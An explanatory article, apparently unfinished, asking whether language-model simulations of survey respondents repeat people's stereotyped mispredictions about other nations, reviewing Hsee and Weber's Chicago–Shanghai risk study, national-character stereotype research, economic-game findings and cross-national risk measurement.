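# Do Language Models Repeat People's Stereotyped Errors About Other Cultures' Choices?

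## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a survey as if they were a particular person. A researcher describes the person in the prompt, the text given to the model, and the model answers for that person. Pollsters, market researchers and social scientists now use this method to simulate respondents from dozens of countries, largely because it costs much less than interviewing people. It is less clear whether the answers for a given country reflect what people there choose or what others commonly assume about them.

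A researcher could tell a model that it is a student in Shanghai who bought a lottery ticket a week ago and has won. The student may take 400 yuan for certain, or flip a coin for 2,000 yuan on heads and nothing on tails. Some students in any city would take the sure money, so the researcher would need to repeat the question for several hundred simulated students in Shanghai and several hundred in Chicago to see which group gambles more. In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) put this question to real students in both cities. The Shanghai students gambled more readily, although both groups predicted the reverse. If a model's simulated Chicago students gamble more, its results match the real students' predictions rather than their choices.

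### Three quantities to compare

A *measured preference* is what people in a country chose, or reported about themselves, in a survey or experiment. One example is the choices the Shanghai students made for themselves. Another is the Global Preference Survey, described in *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, in which Becker, Dohmen and colleagues collected answers on risk, patience, reciprocity, altruism and trust from 80,000 people in 76 countries. Measurements have flaws too, since a hundred or so students at one university represent China poorly and hypothetical lotteries put no money at stake. Measured preferences are still the standard for judging whether the other two quantities are right.

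A *lay prediction* is an ordinary person's guess about what people in some country would choose. Hsee and Weber collected lay predictions by asking the same students what somebody in the United States and somebody in China would choose from the same options. A *misprediction* is the difference between a lay prediction and the measured preference. Hsee and Weber attributed the students' mispredictions to stereotypes. A *stereotype* is a widely shared belief about what members of a group are like, which may or may not be accurate. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the two researchers think the belief in Chinese caution may once have been correct and then become outdated as China changed.

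The third quantity is the *model simulation*, the answer that a language model produces for the person in the prompt.

Hsee and Weber compared measured preferences with lay predictions but did not test a language model. Most evaluations of language models compare simulations with measured preferences but collect no human predictions. Neither comparison can reveal a *shared error*, in which the model departs from measured preferences in the same direction as people's predictions do, beyond what chance or shared measurement noise would produce. A study needs measured preferences, human predictions and model simulations on the same questions to detect one. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, explains why a model's agreement with measured preferences is not enough. The *country label*, the words in the prompt that tell the model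 which country the person comes from, can pull an answer towards the attitudes that surveys measure there or towards what people say about the place, and where the two coincide, the model's output looks the same either way.

### Silicon samples

A *silicon sample* is a set of survey answers produced by a language model told to answer as particular people. The method began with American politics. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) took the demographic details of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and turned them into short backstories. They gave these to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and compared its answers with the human ones. The two matched closely. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports a tetrachoric correlation of 0.90 to 0.94, a measure of association for yes-or-no answers on which 1 is perfect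 agreement. Horton proposed a related idea in 2023, called *homo silicus*, of giving a model preferences and then running it through economic experiments.

Researchers adopted silicon sampling quickly. It accounted for 34% of the papers on language models and surveys in a 2025 review by Buskirk and colleagues. Its typical uses include estimating the spread of opinion, testing the reactions of groups that are hard to recruit, and piloting a questionnaire before giving it to people (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*). *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) notes that some organisations also build simulated respondents into systems that support decisions.

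How well a silicon sample matches people depends a good deal on how a researcher builds it. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), a researcher generated 252 versions of one silicon sample by varying details such as the model, the prompt format and the amount of demographic information. These choices were all defensible, but they led to different conclusions about how well the sample matched people. Any finding about "language models" therefore concerns the particular models and prompts tested. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a quick and a slow way of generating respondents, and both still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

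In studies of stereotypes, the choice between first-person and third-person prompts is especially important. A *first-person prompt* asks the model to answer as the person: "You are a 20-year-old student in Shanghai. Which option do you take?" A *third-person prompt* asks it to predict the person's answer: "Think of a 20-year-old student in Shanghai. Which option would this student take?" The two correspond to the halves of Hsee and Weber's questionnaire, in which students chose for themselves and guessed what others would choose, in either order. Some researchers want such predictions. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, for instance, tested models from the GPT family on the moral values of the "average" person in 48 countries. A first-person prompt is supposed to yield something closer to a choice.

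That is doubtful. Wang gave both kinds of prompt to Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the simulated country averages correlated equally well with the real ones under each, typically at 0.44. If that holds for other models, a first-person answer may be a prediction worded in the first person. Other features of the wording can matter more. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions for 15 groups defined by race or ethnicity and gender. The models produced less stereotyped text when the prompt took the form of an interview, or when it signalled the group by a surname instead of a label such as "Hispanic woman". Switching from "You are" to "Think of" made no reliable difference to how unevenly the models treated the groups. The study did not vary nationality, so its results are only suggestive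 for country labels.

### Country averages and individual people

A silicon sample can match a country's average answer while getting many individual answers wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 real students take the coin flip. A simulation in which 60 students take it matches the average exactly, even if many of them are not the students who really took it. *Aggregate recovery* is how well simulated answers match country averages, and *individual recovery* is how well they match the answers of particular respondents within a country.

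Wang measured both on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. With only gender, age and year of birth in the prompt, the median correlation between the simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Within countries, the median correlation between a respondent's answer and the simulated answer stayed below 0.03 in all four of Wang's main combinations of model and prompt, whereas an ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. Describing the two ends of the answer scale in words, instead of giving only numbers, raised the median from 0.01 to 0.08 on a set of 22 questions, still far short of the regression. Even the 0.52 somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because a correlation can be high when the countries are in the right order but the averages themselves are wrong. When judged on the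 averages themselves, simply averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours beat the full simulation on 41 of the 42 questions.

Wang's two models were small, and larger ones match individuals' answers better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used the same survey with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and built each of 14,000 simulated respondents from one real person's attributes, including personal values. The simulated answers had a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini with that person's own answers, and 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for someone with the same profile. These models too matched the typical answer much better than the individual one. Both studies compared simulations with measured preferences, and neither included lay people's predictions.

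Stereotypes are beliefs about what people in a group are typically like, so a shared error would show up mainly in the averages, but the poor individual recovery is still relevant. Wang interprets it, together with the large effect of the country's name, as a sign that the model attaches a single expectation to each country and barely revises it for the person. Reasoning from national stereotypes would produce this pattern, but so would knowing only the survey averages, so the pattern alone doesn't show which the model is doing.

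### WEIRD societies and a model's default answer

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) applied the term to the societies that psychologists study most. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96% of subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. Their larger complaint was that researchers treated these subjects as representative of all people, even though comparative studies of fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and even visual illusions often found them at the extreme.

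Something similar can happen with a language model. Its *default answer* is the one it gives when the prompt names no country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) includes one prompt that tells the model to answer as a human respondent without specifying a nationality, and another that adds the country. In a study that Wang reviews, Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with values data from 107 countries and territories and found that the models' default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European populations.

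### Four patterns a simulation can show

Invented figures that keep the direction of Hsee and Weber's result make the possibilities easier to tell apart. Suppose 40% of students in Chicago and 60% in Shanghai take the coin flip, people guess the reverse, and the model takes it 38% of the time by default.

| | Chicago | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Measured preference | 40% | 60% |
| Lay prediction | 60% | 40% |
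| Simulation that matches the measurements | 41% | 59% |
| Simulation that repeats the misprediction | 58% | 42% |
| Simulation that projects the model's default | 38% | 38% |
| Simulation that compresses the difference | 48% | 52% |

Researchers hope for a simulation that matches the measurements. One that repeats the misprediction puts the cities in the wrong order, as people do. *Projection* means that the model gives its default answer whichever country the prompt names. In the table, that answer is only 2 points off for Chicago but 22 points off for Shanghai, so a researcher who checked only the American figure would wrongly think the simulation was accurate. *Compression* means that simulated answers differ less between countries, or between people, than real answers do. In the table, the cities stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4. Compression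 was roughly this severe in Wang's main test, where the simulated country averages typically varied only 28% as much as the real ones.

Repetition, projection and compression are all errors, because each gives a wrong figure for at least one of the two cities. Only repetition would mean that the model reproduces people's mistaken picture of other nations. A model with no associations for the word "Shanghai" would still project its default, and compression can come from a general pull towards middling answers. This distinction is easy to miss because researchers also use "stereotyping" for a model's errors about a group, regardless of what ordinary people think. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, conclude that models inaccurately stereotype the moral values of non-Western populations, especially in the Middle East.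 They compared the models' estimates with survey data, but that comparison cannot show whether people would make the same mistakes.

The patterns can also be mistaken for one another. When people guess correctly, a simulation that follows their guesses gives the same figures as one that follows the measurements, so only questions that people get wrong can separate the two. Projection looks like a stereotype in the Shanghai data alone, because the model's default of 38% happens to be close to the lay guess of 40%. The Chicago figures show the difference, since people guess 60% there and the model still gives 38%.

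Compression is harder to rule out. People have the order of the cities backwards, so any move towards the middle is also a move towards their guesses, and compressed estimates of 48% and 52% miss the measured values in the same direction as those guesses do. Compression is easier to distinguish from a shared error on questions where people exaggerate a real difference. If the true figures are 40% and 60% and people guess 30% and 70%, a model that shares their error will overestimate the gap between the cities, while a model that compresses will underestimate it.

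## How people mispredict the choices of other nations

In experiments that compared laypeople's predictions with measured preferences, people often guessed wrong about what foreigners would choose, and sometimes put the countries in the wrong order. The experiments did not involve language models, but a model might repeat the same errors.

### American and Chinese attitudes to risk

Hsee and Weber recruited 99 students at the University of Chicago and 110 at a university in Shanghai for their first study. Each student answered seven versions of the lottery question. The coin flip always paid $2,000 or nothing, while the sure amount ranged from $400 to $1,600 in steps of $200. A student with consistent preferences flips the coin while the sure amount is low and takes the sure amount once it is high enough, so the switching point shows how much risk the student accepts. Hsee and Weber turned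 that point into an index from 1 (never flipped the coin) to 8 (always flipped it). The flip pays $1,000 on average, so a student who cared only about the average payout would score 4 or 5.

The students answered a second set of questions with smaller sums. They then answered both sets again with the sums as losses, imagining that they had to pay a traffic fine. The Shanghai students saw the same numbers in yuan. Hsee and Weber ignored the exchange rate because students in each city spent about 300 units of their own currency a month, which suggested that a yuan meant roughly as much to the Shanghai students as a dollar did to the other group. They used the same questions and index for the students' predictions about the two countries.

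| Average risk index | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own choices | 3.41 | 4.23 |
| Predictions by American students | 4.19 | 3.65 |
| Predictions by Chinese students | 5.03 | 4.28 |
| Predictions by both groups together | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The Shanghai students were close to risk-neutral and the Chicago students were cautious, so "more risk-seeking" here means less risk-averse. The figures give no evidence that the Chinese students were reckless.

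The students' errors varied widely in size. Shanghai students predicted their compatriots almost exactly, at 4.28 against a measured 4.23, but overestimated the Americans by 1.62 points, the largest error in the study. American students underestimated the Chinese by 0.58 points and overestimated other Americans by 0.78. Both groups thus thought Americans were bolder than they were, while only the Americans underestimated the Chinese. That underestimate was clear only for gains, and for losses it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

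The students were wrong about how nationality affects choices, but they predicted the effect of the stakes well. They expected people to take fewer risks with large gains than with small ones, and more risks with large losses than with small ones, and the measured choices followed that pattern.

The samples were small, and Hsee and Weber discarded the scores of students who contradicted themselves, for instance by choosing a small sure gain over a gamble but choosing the gamble when the sure gain was larger. The degrees of freedom they report imply that only 93 of the 209 students remained in the main analysis of predictions.

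### Why both groups guessed wrong

Hsee and Weber considered three explanations. One starts from the finding that people admire risk-taking and believe they take more risks than others do. If people see their compatriots the same way, students in each country should predict that their own compatriots take more risks. The American students did, but the Shanghai students predicted that Americans take more risks.

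Another explanation is that people may assume someone is close to risk neutral when they cannot imagine how that person would feel about a gamble. In earlier work, Hsee and Weber had found that students guessed that an abstract person, such as "the average student", would be closer to risk neutral than they were themselves. If foreigners seem more abstract than compatriots, each group should have placed the other nation closer to neutral than its own. But the American students put the Chinese at 3.65, further from neutral than the 4.19 they gave Americans.

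Both groups' predictions are consistent with stereotypes. Westerns and televised sport present Americans as adventurous, and neither American nor Chinese media usually present Chinese people that way, so students in both cities could have learned the same stereotypes.

Hsee and Weber reached this explanation largely by elimination, since they did not separately ask the students what they believed Americans and Chinese people were like. As further support, they noted that each group held a more stereotyped view of the other nation than its own students held. Shanghai students rated Americans as bolder than the Chicago students did, and Chicago students rated the Chinese as more cautious than the Shanghai students did. But the Shanghai students predicted more risk-taking for everyone, which would produce both differences without any extra stereotyping of foreigners. They also took more risks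 themselves, and may have assumed that other people were like them. That assumption cannot explain why they predicted more risk-taking for Americans than for Chinese people. The main evidence for stereotypes is that both groups made this prediction.

### The cushion hypothesis

Hsee and Weber preferred to explain the students' actual choices with what they called the *cushion hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, people in a more collectivist society such as China can more often turn to relatives and close friends for money, so a failed gamble does less damage. The same bet then seems less risky to them, and they accept it more readily. Other possible explanations were that the Chinese students understood probabilities differently, or that a yuan felt smaller to them than a dollar did to an American.

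They tested the idea in a second study with 66 students at Ohio State University and 65 at another Shanghai university. The students made three kinds of choice:

- a stock that would return either 0% or 8%, or a savings account with a fixed rate
- an essay on a provocative topic that would earn either 60 or 100 marks, or one on a conservative topic with a known mark
- a drug that would shorten a headache by either 0 or 8 days, or one with a known effect

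Relatives can lend money after a bad investment, but they cannot repair a poor mark or make the wrong medicine work. The cushion hypothesis therefore predicts that the two nations will differ only on investments. If they understood probability differently, they would have differed on all three kinds of choice.

The results matched the hypothesis. On an index from 1 to 4, the Americans averaged 2.26 for investments and the Chinese 2.63. The averages for essays were 2.34 and 2.42, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and both groups averaged 2.36 for medicine. The investment questions used percentages, so the value of the yuan could not explain the gap in the investment averages.

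The Chinese students also reported having more people who would help them financially, 6.47 on average compared with 3.41 for the Americans, while the numbers for emotional support were nearly equal. When Hsee and Weber accounted for the number of financial helpers, nationality still had some effect on investment choices, but the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. This is a correlation within one questionnaire, so it cannot establish that having more financial helpers caused the students' choices.

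Chicago Booth also describes a rival "opportunity" hypothesis. Hsee compared China at the time to America during the Gold Rush, when the economy was growing fast and many people profited from taking large risks. This could also produce a difference limited to money, but it doesn't explain the link with financial helpers.

The second study collected no predictions, so it is unknown whether students would have mispredicted the essay choices. Because the stereotype of the adventurous American is not specific to money, people who relied on it would presumably also expect Americans to choose the provocative essay more often. That mistake would exaggerate a difference close to zero, whereas the predictions about the lottery questions reversed the actual difference.

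### Beliefs about national character

Two countries and one kind of choice are a narrow basis for a claim about national stereotypes. Personality psychologists have tested such stereotypes on a much larger scale, although they measured traits instead of choices. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, most of them students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious versus calm. The scales covered the five broad dimensions most personality psychologists use: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

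For comparison, the researchers averaged personality assessments of real people to get a measured profile of each culture. They had ratings of 11,479 people in 47 of the cultures, made by someone who knew the person well, and self-reports from 25,732 people in 30 cultures.

Pairs of raters agreed only modestly about their typical compatriot, with a median correlation of 0.17. But the average over about 81 raters per culture was very stable, with reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.97 for the five dimensions. Raters in each culture therefore shared a picture of their nation, even though their individual descriptions varied a great deal.

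That shared picture had almost no relation to the measured traits. Across cultures, the median correlation between believed and measured levels of a trait was 0.04. Within cultures, the match between the believed profile and the profile from acquaintances' ratings ranged from −0.57 in England to 0.40 in Poland, with a median of zero. Only Poland showed a significant positive match with both the acquaintances' ratings and the self-reports. People also believed the differences between cultures were far larger than those measured. On a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation, German-speaking Swiss raters placed their typical compatriot 28 points higher on conscientiousness than Indonesian raters placed theirs. The largest gap between any two cultures in the acquaintances' ratings was 8 points.

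People can believe that two nations differ in personality when they don't, as with Canada and the United States. Acquaintances' ratings of individuals gave the two countries similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.66, but Canadians' and Americans' descriptions of their own typical members correlated at −0.53. According to a review, *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, Canadians define themselves partly as "not Americans". The review also gives the example of Italy, where northerners, southerners and foreigners agree that southerners are warm and easy-going and northerners are cold and organised, yet direct personality ratings do not distinguish the two groups.

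These raters were describing their own people, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. Terracciano and colleagues cite a panel of specialists in cross-cultural psychology whose judgments of 26 cultures matched the measured traits no better than chance. They also cite a study by Church and Katigbak in which people who had lived in both the United States and the Philippines largely agreed on how typical Americans and Filipinos differ, but the differences they described did not match those in self-reports.

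Critics of the result questioned in particular whether average personality scores are a fair standard for judging stereotypes. McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes*, defended that standard and collected new data from 3,323 raters in 26 cultures. Each rater described a typical male or female adolescent, adult or old person from their own culture, rather than a typical compatriot in general. The new descriptions agreed with the earlier stereotypes and were again only weakly related to measured personality, so describing a more specific group evidently did not make people more accurate.

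The origin of these beliefs is less clear. Terracciano and colleagues regard them as social constructions that people pass on through the media, education, history and jokes. *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of Canadian and American tweets, links them to how each nation writes. If so, a stereotype could reflect something real about a country's language while describing its people's personalities poorly.

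### Guesses about cooperation and bribery

Economic games are closer to the choices that Hsee and Weber studied than personality ratings are, since raters make no decision and lose nothing by being wrong. In *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation* (2016), Dorrough and Glöckner used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or act selfishly. If both cooperate, both do fairly well. If both are selfish, neither gets anything. If only one cooperates, the selfish player takes most of the money.

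The 1,200 players came from Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States, in samples chosen to represent each population. They played once with each partner, knew only the partner's nationality, and stated how much cooperation they expected. Their expectations were strong and similar across countries. These expectations correlated negatively with how people behaved, according to the Max Planck Society's *Clichés about nations govern our actions*. Players often expected the Japanese to be very cooperative, which they were not, and expected little cooperation from Israelis, who were willing to cooperate. Six countries are few for a correlation, but the error resembles the one about risk, because people from different places agreed on the same wrong ranking.

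In this game, people can also mispredict a player's choice without misjudging anyone's generosity. A player who expects a selfish partner has good reason to be selfish too. The Japanese players were generally pessimistic about other nations, which the Max Planck Society suggests is the likely reason they cooperated so little. Someone could therefore be right that Japanese people value cooperation but still mispredict their choices by overlooking what they expected of others.

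*Study finds biases about bribery in certain countries facilitate corruption* (2023) describes a later bribery game that Dorrough and other colleagues ran across 18 nations. Some participants played citizens who could offer a bribe, and others played public officials who could accept it. Participants expected American officials to accept 42% of the time and Russian officials 47%, but the Americans accepted 56% of the time and the Russians 33%. As with Chicago and Shanghai, participants got the order backwards, though here they expected a gap of only 5 points. More generally, they underestimated how often officials from countries without a reputation for corruption accepted bribes.

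### Honesty, and guesses based on oneself

*Honesty, beliefs about honesty, and economic growth in 15 countries* (Hugh-Jones, 2016) measured honesty by asking people from online survey panels to flip a coin at home and paying them $3 or $5 if they reported heads. Nobody could check an individual answer, but about half of a large group should report heads if everyone is honest. If a share *h* reports heads, the estimated share of people who would lie after flipping tails is 2*h* − 1. By this estimate, dishonesty ranged from 3.4% in Great Britain to 70% in China, where about 85% reported heads.

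Each participant then guessed how many people out of 100 in one of the countries had reported heads. Half of them could earn $2 for a guess within 10 points of the truth. Fewer than one in four came that close, whether or not they could earn the money, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Guesses were not higher on average for countries where more people had reported heads. The average guess was about 1.3 points lower for each 10-point increase in the actual share, a slope barely distinguishable from zero.

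Most countries had fewer than 100 usable participants, and a second test of honesty, a music quiz on which people could cheat by looking up the answers, ranked the countries differently from the coin flip. Japan was among the four countries with the most reported heads but had the lowest quiz score, which suggests the least cheating. Hugh-Jones suspects that Japanese participants saw the coin flip as a form of gambling, which is mostly illegal in Japan. It is therefore risky to treat the coin-flip result as a measure of a country's honesty. This is less of an excuse for participants' wrong guesses, since they were predicting reports of that same coin flip.

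In this experiment, people who had reported heads themselves guessed a share about 4 points higher than others did. Hugh-Jones describes this as self-projection, in which people take their own behaviour as a guide to other people's. People who scored well on the quiz also expected more dishonesty. On average, participants expected their compatriots to be less honest than foreigners.

*In Wrong Anticipation* (Goerg, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 2016), a study of 400 German, Israeli and Palestinian students, reports a stronger case of projection. An investor received 10 units of money and could send any amount of it to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Partners also stated how much they expected the investor to send.

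In the first round of experiments, with 90 students, the Palestinian partners expected 7.7 units from fellow Palestinians, 6.9 from Israelis and 6.5 from Germans. The Israeli partners expected 4.2 from fellow Israelis, 3.7 from Palestinians and 4.8 from Germans. Each group expected from foreigners roughly what it expected from its own compatriots, but Israeli investors sent the Palestinians only 2.9 units, and Palestinian investors sent the Israelis 6.2.

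Goerg and colleagues conclude that people know the standard in their own country and wrongly apply it abroad. A second round with 310 students only partly supports this. Israelis again expected roughly 4 to 5 units from everyone and again received much more from Palestinians, and this time also from Germans. But Palestinians now expected clearly less from Israelis than from one another, and Germans underestimated even other Germans, expecting 4.1 units from investors who sent 6.0. Each pairing had at most 18 observations, so some of this variation may be chance.

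Projection and stereotyping produce different patterns of error when a study includes guessers from several nations. If people rely on a stereotype, those from different countries should make similar errors about the same target, as the Chicago and Shanghai students did about Americans. If people project, their errors depend on where they come from and may go in opposite directions, as when the Israelis expected too little from the Palestinians and the Palestinians expected too much from the Israelis. An error shared by people and a model is easier to define for stereotyping, because people make a common mistake that the model could repeat. For projection, a researcher would have to specify which group's mistake the model is supposed to share.

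### Moral stereotypes, and stereotypes that are right

*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) offers a convenient way to measure stereotypes about morality. In the study, 2,212 Americans answered a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. They completed parts of it as themselves, as a "typical liberal" or as a "typical conservative". Their own answers served as the measured preference, and their answers for a typical partisan served as the lay prediction on the same questions. The researchers also compared the predictions with answers from a nationally representative sample of 1,001 people. The method is easy to apply to language models because first-person and third-person prompts use the same two perspectives. However, the groups were political camps within one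 country, so the results aren't direct evidence about nations.

Participants correctly predicted that liberals care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity. But they exaggerated these differences, predicting an average gap of 1.41 points on six-point scales when the real average was 0.57. Liberals exaggerated most, particularly by underestimating how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. Both groups also exaggerated the views of their own side.

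The word "typical" makes such questions ambiguous, because a participant may take it to mean someone who holds every standard view of the camp instead of an average member. Graham and colleagues also compared the predictions with the answers of people who called themselves strongly liberal or strongly conservative. These two groups differed by an average of 0.98 points, less than the predicted 1.41. Questions about a typical Canadian or a typical Japanese person have the same ambiguity, but there is no equally convenient group of extreme members to compare the predictions with.

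Stereotypes do not always exaggerate the differences between groups. Graham and colleagues cite a 1978 study by McCauley and Stitt in which white students estimated characteristics of Black students. The estimates were broadly accurate, and when the students erred, they tended to make the groups too similar. They may have held back because they wanted to appear unprejudiced, which political opponents have less reason to do.

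Gender stereotypes are another accurate case. People in many countries believe that women are warmer and men more assertive, and Terracciano and colleagues report small differences in those directions in both self-reports and acquaintances' ratings. McCrae and colleagues also accept that widely shared stereotypes of some groups are fairly accurate, but maintain that those of national character are not.

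One possible reason is that people can compare men with women, or liberals with conservatives, within their own society, but can seldom compare nations. However, the raters who had lived in both the United States and the Philippines could compare the two, and their shared view still did not match the measured differences.

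## What surveys and experiments measure across countries, and how far they can be trusted

We can judge a prediction about another country only by comparing it with a measurement, and a poor measurement can make a good prediction look wrong. The comparison of Chicago and Shanghai used small student samples. Much larger studies now exist, and they do not all rank Americans and Chinese people in the same order.

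### How the Global Preference Survey measures risk-taking

The polling company Gallup carried out the Global Preference Survey in 2012 as part of its yearly World Poll. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports that interviewers questioned a sample of the general population in each country, typically about 1,000 people, face to face or by telephone. The Chinese sample had 2,574 people and the American one 1,072.

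The risk score combines a chain of five lottery questions with a self-rating. In the German version, the respondent first chooses between a sure €160 and a draw with an even chance of €300 or nothing. Each later question changes only the sure amount, lowering it after a safe choice and raising it after a risky one. For example, a respondent might take the €160, prefer the draw to €80, take €120, prefer the draw to €100 and finally take €110. She values the draw at between €100 and €110, well below its average payout of €150. The five answers sort people into 32 levels.

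Respondents also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Falk and colleagues expressed both answers as distances from the world average and combined them, giving the lottery chain a weight of 47% and the self-rating 53%. They then rescaled the total so that the world average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

The weights came from a trial in Germany. According to the online appendix to *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, 409 undergraduates made choices for real money and then answered a long list of possible survey questions. The researchers kept the questions that best predicted those choices. This method assumes that what predicts behaviour among German students also predicts it elsewhere. Haering and Heinrich (2017) call that a rather strong assumption in *Risk Preferences in China*, a review of the Chinese evidence. They cite work by Vieider and colleagues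 in 30 countries. Survey answers about risk clearly correlated with real-money choices in 19 to 29 of those countries, depending on the question and on whether money could be won or lost.

The survey was otherwise careful. The researchers scaled the sums to each country's median income, had translators check the wording by translating it back, and replaced the word "lottery" with "draw" after it troubled some Muslim participants in a pilot. Some errors remained. In Iran, for example, interviewers quoted all 2,507 respondents sums that were ten times too large, and the researchers could not correct for this.

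Countries differ on this score, but people within them differ far more. Only 9% of the variation in risk-taking lies between countries. Some of the other 91% is measurement error, but Falk and colleagues calculate that the error would have to be about twice as large as earlier studies suggest to explain the imbalance. The samples are large enough to detect even small national differences, and 78% of country pairs differ significantly on risk. So even if Americans take more risks on average, we can infer very little from that about any particular American.

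### Does the 1999 ordering hold?

Hsee and Weber found that Chinese students were more willing to gamble than American students. Regional averages in the Global Preference Survey suggest the opposite. On willingness to take risks, the United States, Canada and Australia together score 0.15, while the 13 countries of South and East Asia score −0.10. China is only one of those 13, so the averages don't establish that Americans score higher than Chinese people.

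Experiments with real money support the older result. L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, tested 2,939 students in 30 countries. For each of 28 lotteries, students chose repeatedly between the lottery and a sure amount from a list. The experimenters paid out one choice at random.

To compare countries, l'Haridon and Vieider estimated how much weight students gave to a chance *p* of winning:

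*w*(*p*) = exp[−*β*(−ln *p*)^*α*]

Here *α* measures how sensitive people are to changes in probability, and *β* measures pessimism, so a higher *β* gives a chance of winning less weight. In the main model, a chance *p* of winning €20 is worth *w*(*p*) × €20.

The *Supplement to "All over the map"* (2019) compares every country with the United States. For gains, *β* is 1.046 for American men and 0.088 lower for Chinese men, a statistically clear difference. Together with the estimates of *α*, these figures imply that a 50% chance of winning €20 was worth about €9.10 to the American students and €9.60 to the Chinese students, compared with €10 for someone indifferent to risk. The Chinese students were more risk-tolerant, as in 1999, but only by about 50 cents. For losses, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

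In Haering and Heinrich's review, surveys with hypothetical lotteries almost always found Chinese respondents less risk-averse than Americans or Germans. One of them, by Rieger, Wang and Hens, covered 6,912 students in 53 countries and found the Chinese the least risk-averse of the three, followed by the Americans and then the Germans. Of five datasets with real money in the review, three showed the Chinese to be less risk-averse than Germans or Americans, and two showed no significant difference.

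That tally makes the evidence on this question look more evenly divided than it is. One of the two null results compared Beijing with Taiwan, so it provides no evidence about Americans. The other, by Kachelmeier and Shehata, had only 40 participants in China and 28 in the United States, too few to detect a difference of the size that l'Haridon and Vieider found.

| Study | Participants | Task | Who took more risk |
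|---|---|---|---|
| Hsee and Weber | Students | Hypothetical lotteries | Chinese |
| Rieger, Wang and Hens | Students | Hypothetical lotteries | Chinese |
| Kachelmeier and Shehata | 40 in China, 28 in the US | Real money | No clear difference |
| Ehmke and colleagues | 96 in China, 120 in the US | Real money | Chinese |
| Haering and colleagues | 140 in China, 129 in the US | Real money | Chinese |
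| L'Haridon and Vieider | Students | Real money | Chinese for gains, no clear difference for losses |
| Global Preference Survey | General population | Hypothetical lotteries and self-rating | Probably Americans, judging by regional averages |

The 1999 ordering therefore holds fairly well for students choosing between a gamble and a sure gain, but it is doubtful for losses. The Global Preference Survey gives no reason to extend it to whole populations. Even Hsee and Weber found it only for decisions about money, so it does not describe willingness to take risks in general.

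The survey and the experiments differ in both participants and method, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Students are younger and better educated than the general population, and they may differ from the rest of the population more in China than in the United States. In a pilot, Vieider and colleagues found almost no difference between students at different places within a country after adjusting for characteristics such as age and gender. This suggests that the choice of university matters little, but it doesn't show whether students are representative of their country.

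The method may matter as much. L'Haridon and Vieider rank the United States, Australia and Germany as the three most pessimistic countries for gains, but the Global Preference Survey puts the group that contains the United States and Australia above the world average for risk-taking. The two sources agree better on Africa. Nigerian students were among the least pessimistic in the experiment, and sub-Saharan Africa has the highest regional score in the survey, 0.34. If the self-ratings explain the disagreement about the United States, Americans may describe themselves as bolder than their lottery choices suggest. Separate national figures for the survey's lottery chain and self-rating could test this.

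L'Haridon and Vieider object that Rieger and colleagues asked students how much they would pay for a chance to win. Buyers can lose what they paid, so the answers reflect dislike of losses as well as attitudes to gains. L'Haridon and Vieider also say the Global Preference Survey relies on a single hypothetical measure, but they consider its representative samples a useful complement to their own richer data on students.

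*The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) compared the existing international data sets and found broadly similar patterns across the world, along with systematic differences between ways of measuring. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of their work, adds that the ranking of countries is very stable among representative samples. But in an earlier check by Falk and colleagues across 47 countries, their risk score had a correlation of only 0.32 with a question in another representative survey about whether adventure and risk are important to the respondent.

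The students in 1999 were guessing what somebody in each country would choose, so their predictions were wrong about students like themselves but may have been less wrong about the general population. The same uncertainty makes it harder to judge a language model that simulates Americans as the bolder nation. The simulation would be wrong for a student choosing between a lottery and a sure gain, but might be right for an average adult asked about risk in general.

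### Three ways of measuring moral preferences

Moral values have no equivalent of the lottery, and the main international studies measure them in very different ways.

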